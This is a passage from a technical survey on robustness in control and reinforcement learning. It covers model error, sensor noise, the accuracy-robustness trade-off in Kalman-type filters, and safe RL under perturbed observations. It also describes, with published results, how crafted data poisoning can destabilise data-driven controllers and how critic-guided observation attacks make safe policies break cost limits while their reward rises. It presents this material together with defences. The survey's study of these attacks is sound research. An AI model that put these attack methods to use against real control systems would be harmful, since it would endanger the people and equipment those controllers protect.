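$$\frac{L\,\epsilon\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\Delta = 5$, a slack of 2 is guaranteed to be enough only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.002. At a perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the policy sensitivity $L$ would have to be below 0.04, a hundredth of the value in the example above. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes the most harmful change of action at every step. In practice, the same slack will often be enough for larger values of $L\epsilon$, but this is not guaranteed. There may also be no slack, if the nominal kernel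 is already the worst in the set for cost.

The other reason is smoothness. A policy whose actions change little between neighbouring states should cope better with both kinds of error, because a model error carries the system into slightly unexpected states and a false reading reports a slightly wrong one. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. It uses a type of algorithm in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates future reward. The method moves each next state to the point within a small radius where the critic's estimate is lowest, and penalises the critic if its estimates change steeply from state to state.

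On a simulated four-legged robot, they estimated how sharply each network responds to small changes in its input:

| Penalty on the critic | Critic's sensitivity | Actor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard learner) | 5.30 | 56.7 |
| 0.00005 | 2.24 | 52.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1.43 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 41.1 |

The strongest penalty reduced the critic's sensitivity by 96.6% but the actor's by only 27.6%. The critic is not used after training, so false readings cause harm through the actor. A 27.6% reduction in the actor's sensitivity increases the tolerable reading error by a little more than a third.

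The benefit for model error was also limited. Chen and colleagues tested the robot in 49 simulated environments with altered friction and body mass, for two gaits. They grouped the environments by distance from the nominal one and compared the lowest average reward in each group. With the weakest penalty, their method beat the standard learner in three of four groups for each gait. In the group furthest from the nominal environment, the standard learner beat all four penalty settings at trotting and three of the four at bounding. Chen and colleagues caution that a smoother actor does not imply robustness to changed dynamics. They did not test the policies with noisy observations.

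Randomness may help in a similar way. A common form of training rewards a policy for keeping its actions unpredictable. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that this training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case reward over a set of altered dynamics, provided that the learner trains on a suitably pessimistic version of the reward. Unlike an ordinary uncertainty set, this set depends on the policy, and it grows as the policy becomes more random.

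A policy with widely spread actions also tends to have a small $L$, as the steering example showed. But a false reading then changes the action distribution little only in comparison with its spread, and the average command still shifts as far as before. Eysenbach and Levine assume that the policy observes the true state, so their theorem gives no guarantee about false readings.

### Tests with both kinds of error

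Few experiments train a controller against model error and then test it on observation error alone, and several mix the two. Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021), in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, modify PILCO, an algorithm that fits a Gaussian process to recorded transitions and improves the policy on the trajectories the process predicts. They keep the Gaussian process's noise level above a chosen minimum, so the policy trains on more uncertain predictions. They expect this to protect the policy against observation noise up to that minimum, and they offer a proof that it also protects against small changes in the system's physical constants.

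The proof has a gap. It starts with an upper limit on the model's prediction, the true next state plus the minimum noise, and then uses it as an upper limit on the true next state. If the prediction and the true next state differ by at most the minimum noise, a change in the physical constants adds to that difference, but the printed proof subtracts one from the other.

The evidence therefore comes from the experiment. Charvet and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum without any perturbation. They then added observation noise and varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, with a single setting for the overall size of the perturbation. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the number of constraint violations over ten training runs.

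| Size of perturbation | No minimum noise | Minimum noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 ± 78 | 7 ± 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 ± 12 | 7 ± 1 |
| 0.15 | 14 ± 10 | 11 ± 3 |
| 0.2 | 25 ± 10 | 24 ± 3 |

The minimum noise made the results much more consistent, but consistency improved most with no perturbation. At the largest perturbation, the median barely changed. The simplest explanation is that the minimum noise prevents some training runs from failing, which Charvet and colleagues also describe as its main benefit. Because both errors share a single setting, it is also impossible to tell how much of the remaining improvement came from tolerating noisy readings.

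A test on a real four-legged robot has the same difficulty. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker trained policies in simulation and ran each 50 times on a Unitree A1. The policy trained with their penalty stood up as well as it did in simulation, while the one trained without it failed to stand. In the walking task, the robot's estimates of its position and velocity were noisy and delayed, and its physical constants also differed from the simulator's. The policy trained without the penalty hardly moved its legs, while the one trained with it bent and moved all four but performed worse than in simulation.

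A third policy, trained across simulators with varied settings, walked better than either. The settings included the robot's mass and motor strength, as well as a sensor delay of up to 40 milliseconds, which is longer than one control step on this robot. The experiment therefore can't show whether the policy walked better because it was trained with delayed readings or because it was trained with varied physics.

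The most direct evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested observation noise separately from changes in the dynamics. They added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the readings in the four cart-pole and quadrotor tasks described earlier. The table shows the average constraint violation rate under this noise for the three standard learners, with and without Fuz-RL, and for RAMU, which Queeney and Benosman designed for model uncertainty.

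| Task | PPO-Lag | CUP | CPPO | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Cart-pole, tracking a path | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Quadrotor, stabilising | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Quadrotor, tracking a path | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.47 | 0.05 |

RAMU broke the constraints less often than PPO-Lag in three of the four tasks, and by a very large margin on the last task, but this advantage may have little to do with its robustness to model error. CUP, which like PPO-Lag has no protection against model error, broke them less often than RAMU in three of the four tasks. The choice of learner therefore mattered at least as much as that protection.

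On cart-pole balancing, RAMU had the lowest violation rate of all seven methods when the physical constants varied (0.20), but the highest when the readings were noisy (0.49). The spread between runs is wide enough that the exact order could be chance, but RAMU's good result under model error did not carry over to observation error.

Fuz-RL reduced the violation rate in nine of twelve comparisons under observation noise, the same number as under changed dynamics. Its training perturbs the states at which it estimates future reward and cost, which seems to help a little with both kinds of error. All of these tests used random noise, so they don't measure the effect of worst-case perturbations.

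### Does protection against sensor noise cover model error?

Conversely, protection against observation error does not guarantee protection against model error, as a well-known result in control theory shows. The result concerns linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, where the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and random noise of known strength affects both the motion and the sensor. The optimal controller has an exact formula. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new reading, and then applies a fixed linear rule to the estimate.

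An optimal controller that can read the whole state exactly has provably good safety margins against model error. In 1978 John Doyle showed that the optimal controller's margins can be arbitrarily small when the readings are noisy and incomplete. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) works through a discrete-time version of his example, in which the system has two state variables and the sensor measures one of them with noise. The optimal controller keeps this system stable only if the system's response to each command is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times what the model predicts, so a motor 0.1% stronger than expected would make it unstable.

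The filter's reliance on the model helps explain the fragility. The controller infers the variable it can't measure by predicting how the system should have responded to its last command, so an error in the model corrupts the estimate as well as the prediction. Memory also makes the controller in the pole example more dependent on its model. With the correct value, $a = 1.2$, it can work out a constant sensor error from successive readings. If it assumes 1.2 when $a$ is really 1.3, its estimate of the sensor error is wrong by half the pole's lean.

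Learning the controller from experience doesn't avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler used gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points to search for a policy with four adjustable numbers, without giving the policy an explicit model. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations. The best policy's expected reward was 8.3% worse than the optimum. The system remained stable only when the motor's response was between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times its nominal value, so a motor 2% stronger than the one in training would still make it unstable.

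Training with larger random disturbances does not prepare a controller for an error in the motor's strength. In Doyle's example, the margins shrink as the disturbances to the motion grow. These disturbances come from outside the loop, and their size doesn't depend on what the controller does. An error in the motor's strength multiplies every command, so its effect grows as the commands get larger.

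Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the commands during training by a random factor, within 10% to 40% of the correct value, which imitates the model error directly. A wider range gave wider margins but worsened performance, so a designer can choose how much performance to give up.

Their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows that fragility varies widely between policies that look equally good. In 25 training runs without the random factor, the best policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, all close to the optimum of 0.0072. One of them could tolerate a response only 1.3% stronger than nominal, while another could tolerate 31%. The training objective measured performance only on a correct model, so it did not favour the second policy.

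Doyle's result is limited evidence about SA-MDPs because an LQG controller is optimal on average for random noise of known strength, whereas an SA-MDP policy has to withstand the worst reading within a radius. A policy trained on worst-case readings might use gentler commands, which could make it less sensitive to the strength of a motor. Doyle's result still shows that a controller designed for imperfect readings is not automatically robust to an imperfect model.

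## Why can an accurate model be fragile to small changes in data?

A model's accuracy is an average over the conditions in its training data, so it doesn't measure how the model performs when conditions differ from those. In Doyle's example, the LQG controller has the best possible average performance when its model is correct, but a motor 0.1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable.

Suppose a car has two speed sensors whose readings, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are identical throughout the recorded data. The formulas $(y_1 + y_2)/2$ and $10y_1 - 9y_2$ both reproduce every recorded speed exactly, so no accuracy score on that data can distinguish them. But if the first sensor later reads 0.05 too high, the average is off by 0.025 and the other formula by 0.5.

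In this example, the designer can choose the less fragile formula without losing accuracy. When sensors are noisy, though, the most accurate formula can also be the most fragile to small changes in the data.

### The accuracy-robustness theorem

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove this for a standard way of estimating a state from noisy readings. The state and the reading follow

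$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t,$$

where the process noise $w$ has covariance $Q$ and the sensor noise $v$ has covariance $R$. The sensor could be a camera with learned software that turns images into positions. The designer estimates $R$ from the training images, and the estimate can be wrong because there were too few of them, because the weather has changed, or because someone has tampered with the camera.

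A linear filter starts from its present estimate $\hat{x}_t$ and predicts the next state as $\bar{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t$. It then corrects the prediction with the new reading:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \bar{x}_{t+1} + K\,(y_{t+1} - C\bar{x}_{t+1}).$$

The gain $K$ sets how far each reading moves the estimate. If the state is a single number that the sensor measures directly, a reading has no effect on the estimate when $K = 0$ and replaces it when $K = 1$.

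The filter's error $P(K)$ is the long-run variance of $x - \hat{x}$, added up over the state variables. Its sensitivity $S(K)$ is the rate at which that error rises as the sensor noise grows. For a single state variable with $A = a$ and $C = 1$,

$$P(K) = \frac{(1-K)^2 Q + K^2 R}{1 - a^2(1-K)^2}, \qquad S(K) = \frac{K^2}{1 - a^2(1-K)^2}.$$

The Kalman filter uses the gain with the lowest error $P(K)$ for the assumed $R$. Al Makdah and colleagues look for the filter with the lowest sensitivity $S(K)$ among those whose error stays below a given level. They find it by minimising $S(K) + \lambda P(K)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on accuracy. They show that each positive weight has exactly one best gain, and that these gains form the frontier of filters whose error and sensitivity cannot both be reduced.

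Take two weights $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, and let $P_1, S_1$ and $P_2, S_2$ be the error and sensitivity of their best gains. Each gain beats the other under its own weight, so

$$S_1 + \lambda_1 P_1 < S_2 + \lambda_1 P_2, \qquad S_2 + \lambda_2 P_2 < S_1 + \lambda_2 P_1.$$

Adding the inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(P_2 - P_1) < 0$, so $P_2 < P_1$. The left-hand inequality then gives $S_2 - S_1 > \lambda_1(P_1 - P_2) > 0$. A larger weight on accuracy therefore lowers the error and raises the sensitivity everywhere along the frontier. The frontier runs from the zero-gain filter, which is completely insensitive to sensor noise because it does not use the sensor's measurements, to the Kalman filter, which is the most accurate and most sensitive of these filters.

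Here are some values for $a = 0.9$, process noise of variance 1 and an assumed sensor noise of variance 0.1:

| Gain | Error if the noise is 0.1, as assumed | Sensitivity | Error if the noise is really 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 5.263 |
| 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.414 | 0.597 |
| 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| 0.915 (Kalman filter) | 0.091 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under the assumed noise, the Kalman filter's error is less than half that of the filter with a gain of 0.6. If the noise variance is actually 1.0, the Kalman filter's error is 42% higher than the other filter's. The two filters have equal error at a noise variance of about 0.41, so the designer must underestimate the variance by a factor of four before the gain of 0.6 is the better choice.

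A robust filter is an ordinary Kalman filter designed for a noisier sensor. Dividing the equations for the best gain by $\lambda$ shows that it is the Kalman gain for a sensor noise of $R + I/\lambda$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The gain of 0.6 is optimal for a noise variance of about 0.99, which explains why it does so well when the variance is 1.0.

### From the filter to a vehicle

A worse estimate matters only if it leads to worse control. Al Makdah and colleagues simulated a vehicle that follows a set path and measures its position with a camera. The designer assumed a noise variance of 0.1 for each coordinate. When the variance was in fact 0.1, the controller with the Kalman filter followed the path more closely than one with a robust filter. When it was 2.5, the controller with the robust filter did better. The Kalman filter kept its advantage unless the noise differed greatly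 from what the designer had assumed.

They also tested six filters of different accuracy on realistic camera errors from the driving simulator CARLA, in clear weather and in rain. The theorem assumes Gaussian errors, which these are not, but the most accurate filter in clear weather still had the largest relative increase in error in rain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure divides the added error by the clear-weather error. If rain added the same amount of error to every filter, the most accurate one would still look the most fragile.

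The main theorem covers stable linear systems. Al Makdah and colleagues extend it to unstable ones if every unstable motion shows up in the readings and no eigenvalue of $A$ has size exactly 1. The simulated vehicle has eigenvalues of size 1 because its position doesn't return to a resting point by itself, so the theorem doesn't cover the driving results, which are numerical evidence.

A more important limit for safety is that $S(K)$ describes an average change in noise. Al Makdah and colleagues contrast this with adversarial robustness, which concerns a single worst-case perturbation. In the one-variable example, suppose an adversary can shift every reading by up to $\epsilon$. The most harmful choice is to shift all of them by $\epsilon$ in the same direction, which moves the estimate by

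$$\frac{K\epsilon}{1 - a(1-K)}.$$

The worst-case shift is $0.99\epsilon$ for the Kalman filter and $0.94\epsilon$ for the filter with a gain of 0.6. Lowering the gain halves the sensitivity to noise but reduces the worst-case shift by only 5%. A filter with a modest gain averages over many readings, which reduces random errors but leaves a constant error almost unchanged.

### Systems that are hard to sense and control

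Some fragility comes from the system itself, rather than from the designer's choice of filter gain. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies this using a simulated cart that moves along a track to balance a one-metre pole. A camera faces the cart, and the controller receives only an estimate of the position of the highest visible point on the pole. The experimenters lowered this point by hiding the upper part of the pole.

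Control theory gives a lower limit on how much any controller must amplify sensor noise in such a system:

$$\text{amplification} \;\ge\; \left|\frac{pq - 1}{p - q}\right|.$$

Here $p$ is the factor by which the pole's lean grows at each step without a push, about 1.066 in this study. The factor $q$ describes a hidden motion in which the cart and pole move together, keeping the visible point still while the lean grows. When $q$ is close to $p$, the controller cannot easily distinguish a falling pole from a steady one. Lowering the visible point brings $q$ closer to $p$, which raises the limit. The limit assumes small angles, where the system is almost linear.

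The perception networks in the study were very accurate, with a typical error of 0.03% of the range of positions for depth images, which record distance directly, and 0.25% for colour images. Xu, Lee and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning policy for each condition. The table shows the share of test runs in which each policy kept the pole up for the full ten seconds, next to the limit the formula gives for the study's masses, length and time step.

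| Height of the visible point | Least possible amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An error of 0.25% lowers the success rate by 42 percentage points when the whole pole is visible, and from 100% to zero when the top fifth is hidden. The perception network is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone isn't enough to predict whether the controller will work. A second type of controller, which applies robust control theory to a fitted linear model, showed a broadly similar pattern. With the whole pole visible, it succeeded 76% of the time with exact positions and 35% with colour images, and at 0.7 metres it always failed.

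In the bottom row, the policy failed even with exact positions, so noise amplification doesn't explain the failure. The policy also received its last 200 readings, which should be enough to work out the hidden motion. Xu, Lee and colleagues suggest that in the harder settings only a nearly optimal policy earns a useful reward, which leaves the learner with little to learn from. The study also differs from a usual test of robustness, because each policy trained with the same kind of readings, including any noise, that it faced in the test.

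### Changes to the training record

A change to the training data does harm in a different way, by altering the model or controller that engineers fit to the data. The size of the change matters less than its pattern. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) notes that errors in the data can be benign if they are small enough or random in certain ways, but not if an opponent crafts them.

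*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) compares deliberate changes to data with random noise. It tests a method that tunes a controller directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without fitting a model first, on 512 recorded steps from a simulated flexible transmission. The attacker can see the record and knows the tuning method, but doesn't know how the transmission works. When the attacker changed the inputs by 10% and the outputs by 5.7%, measured by overall size, 75% of the resulting controllers made the transmission unstable. With the same change to the inputs and a 2.3% change to the outputs, none did. Random noise amounting to 20% of the inputs hardly affected performance.

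These figures come from records with random inputs, which are the most informative kind because they trigger all of the machine's motions. Attacks that did not change the recorded inputs almost never caused instability, so Russo and Proutiere recommend checking those inputs strictly. These checks are easy because the engineers chose the inputs themselves and can keep a separate copy.

It is less clear whether an informative record protects the designer. Russo and Proutiere derive a bound on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters, and the bound is tighter when the record is more informative. Yet their largest attacks caused instability far more often with random inputs than with a simple step input. The bound also fails for large changes. If an attacker shrinks every recorded output almost to zero, the fitted parameters become arbitrarily large while the bound stays finite.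 The proof assumes that an attack can't make the record less informative, but Russo (2022) later argued in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* that an effective attack should do this.

Russo's simplest example shows that the size of a change to the data can be the wrong thing to measure. The true system is $x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t + 0.5u_t + w_t$, and the engineers record random inputs $u_t$. An attacker replaces the recorded inputs with other random numbers from the same distribution. The new numbers are unrelated to how the system moved, but no statistical test on the inputs alone can detect the swap. As the record grows, the estimate of the coefficient 0.5 converges to 0, and the engineers become more confident that the controls have no effect. A test of whether the inputs affect the next state reveals the problem. With 1,000 steps, its statistic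 is about 233 for the true record and 0.15 for the altered one. Russo also constructs subtler attacks that pass the standard tests.

The broadest result requires a large change to the data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who falsifies the recorded states so that the data appear to come from a system with $A + \delta I$ in place of $A$. They prove that if $|\delta| \ge 2$, every linear controller that stabilises the apparent system makes the real one unstable. The attacker doesn't need to know the system or how the engineers will design the controller.

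In the earlier balancing-pole example, the lean follows $x^+ = 1.2x + u$, and the controller pushes with $u = -kx$. With $\delta = -2$, the model estimated from the data is $x^+ = -0.8x + u$. To stabilise that system, the engineers must choose $k$ between $-1.8$ and $0.2$. The real pole then multiplies its lean by $1.2 - k$, which lies between 1 and 3, so the pole falls for every $k$ in that range.

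Below this threshold the guarantee no longer holds. Digge and colleagues prove that some controller always stabilises both systems, but the engineers may still pick one that doesn't. With $\delta = -1.5$, the natural choice $k = -0.3$ cancels the apparent motion exactly but makes the real lean grow by half at every step, whereas $k = 0.5$ would stabilise both. A shift of this size is also hard to hide from anyone who knows the machine. In a simulated chemical reactor, the falsified record diverged exponentially from the real one. Digge and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the design software still found a controller and reported no problem, but this is a weak test of stealth. They suggest that an attack aimed at the weakest directions of the system could succeed with a much smaller change, but leave this to future work.

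Fotiadis and colleagues describe how a defender can mislead an adversary without falsifying any data. The adversary watches a system to learn how best to disturb it. The defender, who knows the dynamics, temporarily adds a feedback signal that changes how the system behaves while the adversary is watching. Whatever learning method the adversary uses, it learns the best attack on the altered system. In simulations of an aircraft, the attacks learned this way did less damage. The adversary's model fits all the data it recorded but is wrong for the system it will attack. The same problem can arise without deception if a machine behaves differently during tests.

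### Corrupted measurements in a Gaussian process

Controllers that learn a Gaussian process are particularly vulnerable to false measurements because their safety margin depends on $\sigma$, which doesn't depend on the measured values. A false value therefore moves the prediction without widening the margin. In the earlier example with one measurement, $\sigma$ is 0.010 at the measured state, and a multiplier of 2 gives an interval that extends 0.02 on either side of the prediction. Adding 0.05 to the measurement moves the whole interval by almost 0.05, and the true value then lies well outside it.

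Most work on this problem is about finding the highest point of an unknown function by sampling it, which is a simpler task than control. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) limits the adversary to a total budget $C$, meaning that the largest possible corruptions in each round add up to at most $C$ over all rounds. In an example from *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), the adversary has a budget of 3.5 and lowers the measurements around the highest point by a third of its height. Standard algorithms can fail under such an attack. The paper's algorithm does not rule out this region, and it finds the maximum after the adversary has used up the budget.

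Repeating measurements also helps. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (2022) averages all measurements taken at the same point before computing the prediction. With $n$ repeats, a total corruption of $C$ moves the average by at most $C/n$, so ten repeats reduce the shift of 0.05 to 0.005. This works because the total corruption is fixed. If an adversary can corrupt a fixed *share* of the measurements instead, taking more of them doesn't reduce the harm to the average. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) drops the limit on the size of each corruption and replaces the standard Gaussian process with a robust version.

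Another option is to widen the margin when the data are surprising. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examines Bayesian linear regression, a close relative of the Gaussian process. If the designer fixes the noise level in advance, the predicted uncertainty can only shrink as data arrive, even if the data are false. The paper's defence instead estimates the noise level from the data, so points that don't fit the rest can raise that estimate and widen the uncertainty. This depends on the false points standing out, so false values that agree with one another could still evade the defence.

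### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Al Makdah and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental and connect it to similar results for image classifiers. The theorem shows that no filter has both the lowest error and the lowest sensitivity, but it compares only filters on the frontier, and an actual controller may be far from it. In the one-variable example, a filter with a gain of 1 is both less accurate and more sensitive than the Kalman filter, so reducing the gain to 0.915 makes it more accurate and less sensitive. Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft policies suggest that trained controllers can also be far from the frontier. Some of those policies performed almost the same as others but tolerated far more model error.

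Even on the frontier, a small move away from the Kalman gain improves robustness and adds hardly any error, because the error curve is flat at its lowest point. Reducing the gain from 0.915 to 0.85 lowers the sensitivity by 13% and raises the nominal error by 5%. Reducing it to 0.6 instead halves the sensitivity but more than doubles the nominal error.

The theorem also assumes a gain that never changes. A filter could instead monitor the differences between its predictions and its readings. For the Kalman filter in the example, these differences should have a variance of 1.17. If the sensor noise is really 1.0, their variance is 2.69. The filter could detect this from a few dozen readings and lower its gain. It would then have the better gain in both conditions, except for a delay while it detects the change. The method has to identify the cause correctly, since rougher motion also makes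 the differences larger but requires a higher gain. It also does little against a constant shift in the readings, which doesn't change the variance of the differences.

Evidence from image classifiers gives less reason to think the trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be avoided. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) penalises a network for responding sharply to harmful changes in its input, and claims to do so without the usual drop in overall accuracy. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) cautions that defences of this kind looked promising until researchers designed attacks specifically against them. A robustness score from a fixed set of attacks can therefore hide the trade-off.

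Much of the harm from corrupted records can be avoided, but with some loss of accuracy on clean data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an adversary who corrupts a share $\epsilon$ of the samples can move their average by an amount of order $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 1% of the samples and 10,000 dimensions, that is about one standard deviation. The plain average is therefore a poor choice, and efficient algorithms can estimate the centre and spread of Gaussian data despite the corruption. The loss of accuracy is easiest to see in one dimension. The median barely moves when someone falsifies a few values, but its variance on clean Gaussian data is about 57% higher than that of the average. Like the Kalman filter, the average is the best estimator on clean data but also the one that a few bad values can move furthest.

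No choice of controller, however, can remove the limit on noise amplification. In the cart-pole study, this limit hardly mattered when the camera could see the whole pole, and depth images then worked as well as exact positions. When the top fifth of the pole was hidden, the policy that used colour images always failed. Changing what the controller could sense helped. Switching to depth images raised the success rate to 69%, and uncovering the pole while keeping colour images raised it to 58%.

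## What happens to safe policies when their observations are perturbed?

The cart-pole policies in Xu and colleagues' study only had to keep a pole up, so a bad reading could only make them worse at their task. A policy trained for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) must earn reward while keeping cost within a budget, and a false reading can raise both reward and cost. For example, if a car's speed reading is too low, the car will speed up, earning more reward by covering more ground but incurring cost by breaking the speed limit.

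Early work on false readings measured only their effect on reward. According to Liu and colleagues, a series of studies beginning in 2017, including *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), found that small, deliberately chosen changes to a network's observations can drastically reduce the reward it earns. In their own paper (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Liu and colleagues measured how such changes affect the cost.

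### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost budget. A tempting policy therefore always exceeds the budget. In their Run tasks, where a robot earns reward for distance, exceeding the speed limit is tempting. In their Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle but incurs a cost for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle, so following the whole circle is tempting. If a problem has no tempting policies, the designer can ignore the cost and train for reward alone.

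A policy $\pi$ that acts on false readings $\nu(s)$ still maps true states to actions, so the combination of $\pi$ and $\nu$ is itself a policy. If the false readings make an optimal safe policy earn more reward than it did before, the combination earns more than the best safe policy. It is therefore tempting by the definition above and must be over budget, which we can conclude without calculating its cost.

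A policy that earns less reward than the best safe policy can still be safe. A parked car, for example, earns no reward but never breaks the speed limit. An adversary that tries to lower the reward may therefore only slow the car down, without making it break the limit.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy in a problem with tempting policies has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. A policy with a lower expected cost can't be optimal, because using a tempting policy some of the time would raise the average reward while staying within budget. Suppose the budget is 5, and one policy earns 80 at a cost of 3 while a tempting policy earns 100 at a cost of 13. If the car chooses between them at random before each run, using the tempting policy one time in five, its average cost is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 13 = 5$ and its average reward is 84.

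The proof requires a class of policies that can remember the coin toss for the whole run. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, this requirement makes no difference, because some stationary policy gives the same average reward and cost as the coin toss. It can matter for a restricted class, such as neural networks of a fixed size. Liu and colleagues remark that the larger class is usually unnecessary, because the achievable combinations of reward and cost normally form a connected set. Connectedness guarantees a policy with a cost of exactly 5, but such a policy could still earn less reward than one with a cost of 3.

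The result, like the budget, concerns an average over runs. If a policy's expected cost equals its budget, any perturbation that raises that cost will push it over the budget.

### The attacks and their results

Liu and colleagues tested policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag in the earlier tables) on the Run and Circle tasks, using three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". For each of the six combinations of task and robot, they trained policies from five random seeds and ran each policy for 50 episodes under each type of perturbation. The perturbation radius was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots, and the cost budget was 5 throughout. Episodes lasted 300 steps in Circle and 200 in Run, except for the drone's Run episodes, which lasted 100.

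Their two main attacks use the policy's *critics*, which are networks that estimate future reward and cost after each action. At every step, the highest-cost attack searches the allowed readings for the one that leads the policy to the actions with the greatest estimated future cost:

$$\nu_{\text{cost}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B^{\epsilon}(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

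Here $Q_c$ is the cost critic, and the false reading $\tilde{s}$ again affects only the policy. The highest-reward attack uses the reward critic $Q_r$ instead. Both attacks search by following the gradient through the critic and the policy, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also drew readings at random from the same set and ran an older attack by Zhang and colleagues that changes the policy's action distribution as much as possible.

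The table gives the mean cost per episode. The last column shows how the highest-reward attack changed the mean reward.

| Task | No perturbation | Random | Largest action change | Highest-cost attack | Highest-reward attack | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
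| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

Every policy met its budget with correct readings but exceeded it by a wide margin under both main attacks. In Car-Run, the car's violations rose from almost none to 184 in 200 steps. Its reward also rose by 11%, so an operator who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

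The budget result can't explain this by itself, because most of the trained policies were far below their budget. The car in Car-Run had a mean cost of 0.16 and could have committed another 4.8 violations per episode without exceeding its budget. But it had little margin below the speed limit. Reward in Run roughly tracks speed, so a car that breaks the limit at almost every step for 11% more reward must have been driving just below it before its observations were perturbed. Mean cost doesn't show how close the car comes to the limit, because each step costs 0 below the limit and 1 above it.

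Attacks on the reward did much less harm to safety. In four of the tasks, Liu and colleagues tried an attack that minimizes the reward. It cut the mean reward by between 65 and 180, but the mean cost never rose above 1.2. The older attack barely affected the cost in Car-Run but raised the drone's cost above 40 in both tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that this attack is a poor way to make safe policies violate their constraints, which is too sweeping given the drone results.

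### Where reward collapsed

The highest-reward attack should maintain or raise the reward, and it did in four of the six tasks. The reward fell by a third in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. An operator would notice the second drop. The argument about tempting policies doesn't apply to Drone-Circle because the attack failed to maintain the reward there, but the cost still rose to four times the budget.

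The rise in cost may also understate the danger in Drone-Circle. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that stronger perturbations ended most episodes early on this task. Total cost fell even as violations per step increased, because a drone that crashes early has fewer steps in which to accumulate violations.

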